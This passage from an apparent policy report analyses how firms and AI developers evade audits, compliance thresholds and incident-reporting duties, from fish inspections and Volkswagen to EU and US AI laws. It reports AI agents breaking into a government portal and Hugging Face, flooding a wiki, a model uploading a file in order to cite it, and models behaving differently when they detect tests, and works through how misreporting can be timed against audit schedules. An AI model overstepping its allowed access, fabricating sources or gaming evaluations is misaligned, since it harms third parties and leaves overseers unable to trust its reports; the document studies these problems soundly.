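Vendors also learned to hide their sales from inspectors. Some kept the hake out of sight, and others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made that claim, though many of these vendors told the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tactics. The shoppers found no vendor using them in areas where the government had only run an information campaign for consumers. An official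 count of openly displayed hake would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of inspections.

Inspecting fish vendors twice a week instead of once didn't help. Sales fell by 7.0 points with twice-weekly visits and 16.2 points with weekly ones, though chance could explain the difference. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors who saw inspectors more often learned sooner what the inspectors overlooked. In Zou's study, more frequent monitoring seemed to work better, probably because an air filter collects particles the same way no matter what polluters know about it. An auditor who reads an AI developer's documents and interviews its staff is more like the fish inspector, since the developer can learn which questions the auditor asks and which files the auditor never opens.

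The experiment lasted only a month and involved small traders who had little reputation to lose. The shoppers could record whether a stall sold hake but not how much. The results convinced the fish service to make its enforcement less predictable, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Surprise inspections would not have caught Volkswagen, because software in its diesel cars detected the conditions of the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only then. In September 2015, the EPA announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

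Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. The test couldn't show why the Volkswagens exceeded the limit or how many other cars had the same fault. Regulators needed further tests and the company's admission to establish that it had cheated. We also can't infer from this case how common such cheating is, because it became famous for being so extreme.

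### Twelve rounds of reports

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI developers. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports to an auditor every six months for six years, or 12 rounds. Its main example is the EU's law on online platforms. In each round, the firm reports a rate between 0 and 1, such as the share of moderation decisions a platform gets right. In most versions, the auditor checks four of the 12 rounds.

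When the auditor checks a round, the simulation reveals the true rate. The auditor flags the report if it differs from the true rate by more than

tolerance = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

where r is the reported rate and n is the number of cases behind it. The tolerance allows for honest sampling error, which would exceed it about one time in 20. At a reported rate of 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, it is 0.031. A firm that reports 0.50 when the truth is 0.45 has made an error of 0.05, so the auditor will flag it in any round that is checked.

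Suppose the auditor checks rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12. A firm that overstates its rate by 0.05 in every round fails the first check. But if the firm knows the schedule, it can report honestly in those four rounds and overstate in the other eight. The auditor then finds four accurate reports and never detects the misreporting. Choosing the four rounds at random makes no difference if the auditor announces them in advance.

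Keeping randomly drawn dates private makes a difference. Burnat and Davidson tested two simple strategies against private dates, each in 30 runs. One firm overstated its rate in every round, and the other guessed which four rounds the auditor would check and was honest only in those. The auditor caught both firms in every run, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

Guessing works badly because there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, and the guessing firm escapes only if the auditor chooses exactly the four it guessed. A firm that misreports less often has a much better chance. It escapes two times out of three if it overstates in a single round, 42% of the time if it does so in two, and 25% if it does so in three. Private audit dates therefore work well against habitual misreporting but offer less protection against a single important lie, such as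 a false test result for a developer's most dangerous model.

#### Small samples

A firm can also make its reports harder to check by basing them on fewer cases. At a reported rate of 0.5, the tolerance grows from 0.031 with 1,000 cases to 0.098 with 100. The error of 0.05 then falls within the tolerance, so the auditor can't distinguish the false report from an honest one that is off by chance. Checking all 12 rounds wouldn't help, because each report would pass separately.

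Burnat and Davidson tried two changes to the auditor's rules. With a *minimum sample*, the auditor flags any checked report based on fewer than 500 cases. With *escalation*, the auditor plans to check only rounds 5 and 9, but if it finds a gap above 0.04, it checks every later round. The table compares these rules with checks in rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12, all on dates the firm knows.

| Firm's strategy | Four fixed checks | Four fixed checks and a minimum sample | Escalation |
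|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates in every round, 1,000 cases | Caught in round 3 | Caught in round 3 | Caught in round 5, then checked every round |
| Overstates only in unchecked rounds | Never caught | Never caught | Never caught |
| Overstates in every round, 100 cases | Never caught | Caught in round 3 | Checked more often but never caught |

The minimum sample solves the problem of weak evidence. At a rate of 0.5, the auditor needs about 385 cases to detect an error of 0.05, so a minimum of 500 leaves some margin. But the rule also flags honest firms that have only 100 cases to report, and the auditor needs a way to tell them apart from firms that left cases out.

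Escalation reduces the number of unchecked rounds once the auditor has a reason for suspicion. A firm that always overstates gets four unchecked rounds, compared with eight under the fixed schedule. Escalation doesn't help if the firm is honest in rounds 5 and 9, because nothing then triggers the extra checks. To deal with both problems, an auditor would need to set a minimum sample and keep the inspection dates private.

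More checks also mean more false accusations. When Burnat and Davidson gave an honest firm realistic sampling error, four checks flagged it at least once in 17% to 20% of runs. A stricter standard of proof reduced this to 6.5% or less, but delayed detection of a firm that picked the most favourable of five defensible measurements in each round. Under the fixed schedule, the auditor took 4.2 rounds on average to catch that firm, up from 2.7.

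The simulation does not estimate how real firms behave. Its firm gains nothing by misreporting and loses nothing when the auditor catches it, so the results can't show which strategy a firm would choose. Burnat and Davidson chose the overstatement of 0.05 and the drop from 1,000 cases to 100 to expose the weaknesses they wanted to study. The simulated auditor also learns the exact truth in every round it checks, whereas a real auditor of a frontier model would have to estimate it with imperfect tests.

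### AI models prepared for tests

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, so it is too early to compare how frontier developers behave during and between compulsory audits. In the documented AI cases, which are closer to Volkswagen's emissions case, the model people tested differed from the one the public received.

The best-known dispute concerns LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but the version that came second in LMArena's ranking was an unreleased one that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and hadn't interpreted LMArena's policy the way it expected developers to. LMArena changed its rules and published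 more than 2,000 of the comparisons.

LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AINews reports. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. The customised version had done well partly because of the length and formatting of its answers. When LMArena adjusted for these, the customised version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

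Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name on the site. Meta's launch announcement also attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". However, heise online found no notice on the ranking that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher scores.

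In January 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was in a position to know, but he was also leaving to start his own company and criticised Meta's AI division in the same interview.

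*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 unreleased Meta models on LMArena's main ranking and another 16 on its ranking for models that handle images, so Meta had many versions to choose from. If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result, luck alone will raise its score. For example, if 27 equally good models have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 20 points better than it is. The simulated firm that chose among five measurements benefited in the same way.

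#### Special versions, tuning and deception

A *special version* is a model that the developer prepares for an examiner and doesn't offer to the public. Developers can have good reasons to make one. For example, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, and METR knew what it was testing. Meta's customised Maverick was also a special version, but it made the released model look better, and many readers of the ranking didn't know about it.

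*Ordinary tuning to a test* changes the model that everyone gets. A developer might train its model on problems that resemble a popular benchmark, or teach it to write the long, neatly formatted answers that voters like. The score then exaggerates how well the model does on other tasks, but it was still earned by the released model. The Decoder thinks other developers probably optimise their models for rankings too. An examiner can reduce the problem by using questions that developers haven't seen.

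*Deception* depends on what the developer wants the examiner to believe. The Volkswagen case is clear because the company hid its software from regulators and admitted its guilt. Meta broke no explicit rule and disclosed that the version was experimental, though not prominently enough for LMArena. The public evidence that Meta disclosed this poorly is stronger than the evidence that it intended to mislead, which comes mainly from LeCun's remarks.

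LMArena is also a private website that cannot fine anyone. The dispute suggests that a developer may submit a customised model when a good ranking is valuable and the rules are loose. It is weaker evidence of what the same company would do in a state audit, where a false statement could lead to a penalty. No court has decided whether SB 53's ban on materially false statements covers accurate test results from a version the developer never released. Auditors could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring developers to state in writing which version they submitted and how it differs from the public one. The statistical tests for model substitution could help auditors check that statement.

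An audit can produce a misleading result even when the developer submits the right model and intends no deception, if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Keeping the audit date secret doesn't solve this problem, because the model can recognise a test from the questions themselves. Auditors could instead study what the model does in everyday use, but for models used only internally, the developer holds nearly all records of that use.

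## Staying outside the rules by design

A developer can avoid inspections by designing its models or its business so that the rule doesn't apply, whereas one that behaves well only on inspection days still has to deal with an inspector.

Suppose a company is planning a model that would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it decides that a smaller, less capable model will satisfy its customers and trains that instead with 0.9 × 10^25 operations, this is *lawful avoidance*, because legislators set the threshold to exempt such models from the extra duties. If it trains the larger model and tells the Commission that it used 0.9 × 10^25 operations, this is *unlawful evasion*. If it finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with 0.9 × 10^25 operations in order to escape the extra duties, this is *avoision*, which means keeping to the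 letter of a law while defeating its purpose. An outsider who sees only the reported 0.9 × 10^25 can't tell which of these has happened.

### Scope, exemptions and lighter categories

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) divide avoision under the EU AI Act into three tiers: falling outside the Act's scope, using an exemption, and entering a category with lighter duties. They count conduct as avoision only if it is legal, works against the Act's purpose and saves the firm money.

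Yew and colleagues' historical example for *scope* is genetically modified crops. When the EU began to regulate these, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified. Plant breeders had used both methods for decades, so the rules can't be the only reason producers used them. An AI company could similarly put a person between a model and the people it affects, and argue that the person makes the decisions. But people tend to rely too much on advice from AI, so this may not make anyone safer. Yew and colleagues recommend that the EU state that the Act still covers such arrangements. The crop example also suggests a broader fix, which is to define a regulated product by what it does instead of how the firm made it. Compute thresholds instead define a model by how much computation the developer used to train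 it.

International rules allow whaling for scientific research, and Japan used this *exemption* to kill about 330 whales a year. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could label product development as research. The fix is to attach conditions to an exemption. For example, a technical standard could list what a company must publish to qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. Frontier developers have little use for that exemption, because it doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. Courts can also interpret exemptions narrowly, as they did in American patent cases where defendants claimed that commercially useful work was experimental.

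As an example of using *categories* to avoid rules, Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck, which faced less demanding environmental rules. They also say that Chrysler removed seats after import to save tax, but it seems to have been Ford that did this, with vans. A federal appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, so a classification that a company considers clever can turn out to be unlawful. In AI, a company might present a product for schools as a general-purpose model, because the Act places more duties on high-risk educational systems. Yew and colleagues suggest having independent assessors judge the risk instead of the company.

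Yew and colleagues mostly hypothesise about what AI companies might do. They found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new, so they argue largely from precedents in other industries. In one of their few cases involving an AI company, Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because the relevant processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, also expects companies to split up or rebrand systems to escape thresholds, but offers no data.

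Frontier developers may have less financial motive than smaller firms to design around the rules. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. A start-up might redesign its product to save €400,000, but that sum is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. A frontier developer would have more reason to redesign a model if the rules threatened to delay its release.

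### French firms with 49 employees

*Bunching* is the clustering of firms just below a legal threshold. Economists can detect it without knowing the firms' motives by comparing the number of firms just below the threshold with the number they would expect if the distribution of firm sizes were smooth.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. For example, these firms must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and share profits with their staff. In tax data on manufacturers in 2000, the number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12% of firms stayed at 49 employees for two years in a row, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

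Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the rules with a model in which better managers run larger firms. A firm with n employees bears an extra yearly cost, measured in average annual wages, of

0 if n is 49 or less

0.023 × n − 0.94 if n is 50 or more

The 50th employee therefore adds a cost of about 0.21 annual wages, or roughly €6,700, on top of that person's pay. Each further employee adds 2.3% of a wage. In the model, a firm grows past 49 only if it is productive enough to employ about 59 people. The fixed part of the cost, −0.94 annual wages, is surprising because it is negative. It may reflect savings from the better records the law forces firms to keep.

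By this estimate, the rules cost France 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, found a much smaller effect using a different measure. In their model, removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%.

Researchers also dispute whether the firms were really that small. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated firm sizes from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate than the figure on a tax return, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that reported too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold, so many firms seem to have grown past 49 and misreported their size. They ran little risk, because the figure didn't affect their taxes and misreporting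 it brought no tax penalty. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once the *reported* number passed 49, which suggests that misreporting helped firms escape the duty to have one.

Garicano and colleagues also saw a weaker jump in payroll data. They say their cost estimate still holds because it depends mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above 50. Askenazy and colleagues object that such estimates assume larger firms fully obey the rules. The French evidence shows that firms respond to a threshold, but the reported spike is poor evidence that they stay small. An AI developer also calculates its own compute, and outsiders would struggle to check the figure. But lying is riskier for the developer, because the Commission can fine it for incorrect information.

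### Models near 10^25 and 10^26 operations

We know of no comparable study of AI developers, although few researchers may have looked. The available compute estimates don't show an obvious cluster. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5. Both are well above the European threshold and well below the American one of 10^26. GPT-4 came out before either threshold existed, so its developer can't have been aiming for the gap between them.

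DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has attracted more attention for using little compute. Its published figures for its V3 model, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, imply that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations under the 6ND formula. That is well below the European threshold, at about a third of it. DeepSeek also had reasons unrelated to the AI Act to save compute, including cost and American export controls.

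Researchers would need many models to find bunching, and there aren't many yet. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26 in April 2025. By the end of 2028, it forecasts 165 models above 10^25 (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Companies have also had little time to react to California's law, which took effect only in January 2026, so researchers can learn little from models trained earlier about how developers respond to the American threshold.

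Most developers don't publish how much compute they used, and errors in outside estimates would make a cluster of models just below a threshold harder to detect. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 operations would then have an estimate above 10^25 about 44% of the time. If ten developers had aimed for that figure, the estimates would probably put four or five of them above 10^25. Developers may also count operations differently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to measure operations for different types of systems.

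The AI Office could detect bunching better than outsiders can, but the notices it receives cover only models that have crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. It would also need compute figures for models just below the threshold, which it could request because providers of general-purpose models have to document their training compute.

Bunching at the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws would be even harder to find, because many AI companies are private and few have revenue near that amount. Any bunching would probably also be limited to a narrow range of revenue. If complying costs a developer $5 million a year and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it would turn away at most $25 million of sales to stay below the threshold. A company that expected $600 million in revenue would gain more by growing. Splitting the business into several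 companies wouldn't help, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

#### Models that another company modifies

A company can also build on someone else's model instead of training its own. According to *Fine-Tuning Foundation Models Under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the software firm SoftwareSeni, the company itself becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could add almost 2 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that amount would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The original developer would still have duties for its own version.

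If the original model's compute is unknown and the model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25. SoftwareSeni adds that many providers haven't published detailed figures, so companies may often need this rule. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that the AI Office knew of no modification large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk duties. That report seems to describe a draft of the EU's guidelines, and larger modifications may have appeared since.

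### A simulation of clear and vague rules

With no real data available, *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated what happens when a rule becomes easier for firms to read. In each run, 80 firms chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. They learned from their own profits and copied successful competitors. The legal limit on risk started at 0.58, and a firm counted as "just inside the line" if its risk was no more than 0.045 below the current limit.

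The simulation compared a vague rule with a *machine-readable* one, written so that software can test whether a firm complies. A redesigned machine-readable rule made audits less predictable and added a review if there were signs of consumer harm.

| Rule | Share of firms just inside the line | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, with regular updates | 0.409 | 0.194 |
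| Machine-readable, with more audits only | 0.408 | 0.196 |
| Redesigned, with the same audit budget | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Making the rule clearer moved more firms close to the limit, and neither regular updates nor extra audits did much to reverse this. The redesign did better, mainly because of the reviews triggered by harm. But the regulator intervened more than twice as often as under the plain machine-readable rule. The audit budget doesn't seem to include these reviews, so a real regulator would probably have to spend more.

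The numbers can't predict how real firms will behave, because the cost, harm and profitability of each strategy are invented. Part of the result is also close to an assumption, because the model has firms adjust faster and copy each other more often under clearer rules. When a clearer rule only made the regulator's measurements more precise, the share just inside the line was 0.376, not much higher than under the vague rule. The redesign's advantage disappeared when "just inside" covered a wider range of 0.08.

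The simulation shows that firms can end up near a line just by trying strategies and copying the profitable ones. In the regulator's readings, the share of firms just inside the line rose from 0.281 to 0.403, almost three times the real increase. So when a regulator clarifies a rule and then sees more firms near the line, some of the increase may come from more accurate readings as well as from firms moving.

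### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case designation

A fixed threshold is easy to apply and predictable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a treaty to limit AI training, favours compute thresholds because they are objective and let authorities act early. But a company that can calculate its compute before training starts can also plan a run that stays just below the threshold.

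The threshold may also become outdated. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models could soon pass 10^25 operations. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

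It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Its spokesman told Out-Law in 2025 that many models were probably above it, and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point favours raising the threshold so that the AI Office can concentrate on the most advanced models, but the second favours lowering it so that efficient models don't escape the rules.

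The alternative is to let an authority designate models individually. The AI Act allows this as well, so the Commission can place the systemic-risk duties on a model below 10^25 operations if it judges the model capable enough. The possibility of designation makes it less attractive to stay just under the line. Let s be what a company saves by escaping the extra duties, k the income it loses by selling a weaker model, and π the chance that the Commission designates the model anyway. Staying below the threshold pays if

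(1 − π) × s > k

If the company saves €5 million and loses €3 million in sales, staying below the threshold is profitable only if the probability of designation is under 40%. If a more efficient training method lets the company stay below without losing any sales, it has nothing to lose by trying. The Commission can still bring the model under the rules by designating it, but only if it notices how capable the model is.

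Designating models below the compute threshold takes expertise, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. If the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations is right, the unit would have about four models per employee before it looked at any below the threshold. Designation also makes planning harder for companies that aren't trying to avoid the rules, and gives the developer and its government a decision to lobby against. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using compute mainly as a first filter for models that need closer examination, which would reduce the number of cases that require judgement.

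The EU's system is close to that. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can contest this when it submits its notification, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General-Purpose AI Model Providers*. The American state laws appear to give no agency a similar power to add or remove individual models. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations would therefore stay outside these laws, however dangerous it was, unless its developer trained it further or the legislature changed the definition.

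## Undisclosed internal use and late incident reports

Some duties don't apply to a model that its developer never releases, even if the model is far above every compute threshold. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that developers will use the most advanced AI systems inside their own companies first, and that governance of this *internal deployment* appeared absent.

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why rules tied to release miss internal use. A release is a definite event, after which customers, researchers and competitors can notice problems. Inside a company, a model may move gradually from an experiment to everyday work without any outsider noticing. The internal version can also be riskier than the public one, because staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and give it permission to change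 code or start training runs.

At least two incidents in 2026 involved internal models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to an internal research model and says the models involved had reduced safeguards. In June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards broke into an Australian government website, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A duty that began at release would not have covered either model.

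### Internal use under EU, California and New York law

According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act's article on scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. An internal coding agent with access to the company's servers would probably count as such a system. Recitals guide courts but don't create duties by themselves, so a developer could still contest this reading.

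Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research shouldn't cover a model that speeds up commercial development. Even if the Act applies to such a model, the EU's code of practice ties detailed model reports to market release. If the model stays inside the company, the AI Office would mainly receive a high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use, in nearly identical words. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or the importance of the work. The developer has to publish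 a release report only when a third party gets the model, so the public may not know that an internal model exists.

California and New York have different rules for how a developer can change the schedule of its quarterly summaries of internal risk. A developer in California can specify another reasonable schedule in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the state office to agree to a different schedule, so the office can refuse a developer that wants to report once a year.

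These summaries don't have to include test results, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking them independently. Kwon and Casper also describe a developer that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March, the model may be much more capable, even though the developer judged each change too small to report.

### What starts the clock

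California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a developer might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, which keeps it from postponing the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

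Suppose a model causes a critical incident on 1 March, an engineer finds convincing logs on 1 May and a committee confirms the incident on 20 May. The deadline to report it in New York is 4 May. In California, the deadline is 16 May if finding the logs counts as discovery, and 4 June if only the committee's confirmation does. Both deadlines depend on when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happened, so a developer that never reads its logs may never face a deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure within 24 hours.

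Most incidents so far would not trigger either reporting deadline. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the incidents that California considers critical, which include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

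The EU's code of practice has a wider definition of an incident. Its signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### When companies knew and when they told

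| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September (email sent) | 24 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Before OpenAI's role was public, EU officials say | 16 July (attack); later (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI, German wiki | May 2026 | Weeks before September, Reuters says | Unclear | 4 September |
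| Anthropic, three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | Before the public, EU officials say | 30 July |
| OpenAI, file uploaded to cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September 2026 |

The Medicare case has the most complete record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages at a senator's request. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84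 days from 18 June, the date of the breach in American time.

The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, Australian time, when SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government was responsible for part of this last delay. An official at Services Australia had told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

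OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols were "not up to scratch". The size of the review may explain the almost eight weeks OpenAI took to find the breach, but not the four weeks between recording it and sending an email.

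If the American deadlines had applied from 12 August, New York's would have passed on 15 August and California's on 27 August. But New York's law wasn't yet in force, and a breach that injured nobody probably wouldn't have counted as critical in either state. The American reports also go to state authorities, so a developer could meet both deadlines without telling Services Australia.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The earliest breach by Anthropic's models was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of it at least three months after it happened.

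The wiki incident became public because outside researchers found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed its role a day after the researchers published their report. It said that it had treated the episode as *misalignment* (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or instructions) rather than as a security incident, and that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web agrees that the wiki posts don't fit the European categories cleanly, but points out that OpenAI had already signed a code with reporting deadlines.

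On 16 September, OpenAI voluntarily published six more cases and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one case from October 2025, in which a model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. OpenAI published this case about 11 months later. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

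OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that affect a third party, have no fixed timetable, which may be why the Medicare breach was not among the six. Some delay is reasonable because publishing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it could help other attackers. But the victim can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, so developers should have a short deadline for notifying it privately, even if publication takes longer.

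### Silence, confidentiality, delay and concealment

Critics may accuse a developer of hiding an incident that it had no duty to disclose. Testing the accusation requires the facts of the incident and the text of every law that could apply. On the available evidence, there was probably no duty to disclose the wiki posts.

*Lawful confidentiality* means that the developer informed the authority but the public may not see the report. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that California's incident reports are also closed to records requests, and that companies' trade secrets may be redacted even from legislators' copies. A developer that relies on confidentiality should be able to show that the authority received the information and that a law protects it. From 2028, New York must produce a yearly report with anonymised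 totals, which should at least show how many critical incidents its office has reviewed.

To establish *late disclosure*, an investigator needs to know when the reporting period began and when the authority received the notice. The developer usually holds the evidence for the first date, such as an engineer's message or a security log entry. Both dates are fairly clear in the Medicare case, but whether OpenAI missed a legal deadline is much less clear. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, an Australian assistant minister said that OpenAI's report was neither timely, complete nor properly addressed, but government sources thought it unlikely that the company had broken Australian law.

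To establish *deliberate concealment*, an investigator would have to prove intent by showing that someone knew about the incident and either withheld it despite a duty to report it or misled people about it. Internal messages, deleted logs, false answers to a regulator or testimony from staff could prove this, but a long delay alone could not. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. If the report is true, they chose to stay silent, but this would be unlawful only if they had a duty to disclose it. A company spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

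### Staff, victims, researchers and reporters

Staff are the only independent source for incidents that leave no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department may have no protection under these provisions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators, and that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes smaller harms. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating an employee who has raised a concern, but employees may hesitate to rely on a policy that the company enforces.

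Victims' logs can reveal an attack to people who don't depend on the developer, but only if the victim checks them. Services Australia apparently learned of the June breach from OpenAI's email and then used its own logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted.

Outside researchers need public traces or the company's permission to investigate an incident. The researchers who uncovered the wiki incident rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, which anyone with enough patience could have done. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

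Journalists can find out what a company knew and when, which a website's edit history can't show. But they often rely on anonymous sources, whose motives and accuracy are hard to judge. The official emails Australia released gave much firmer dates.

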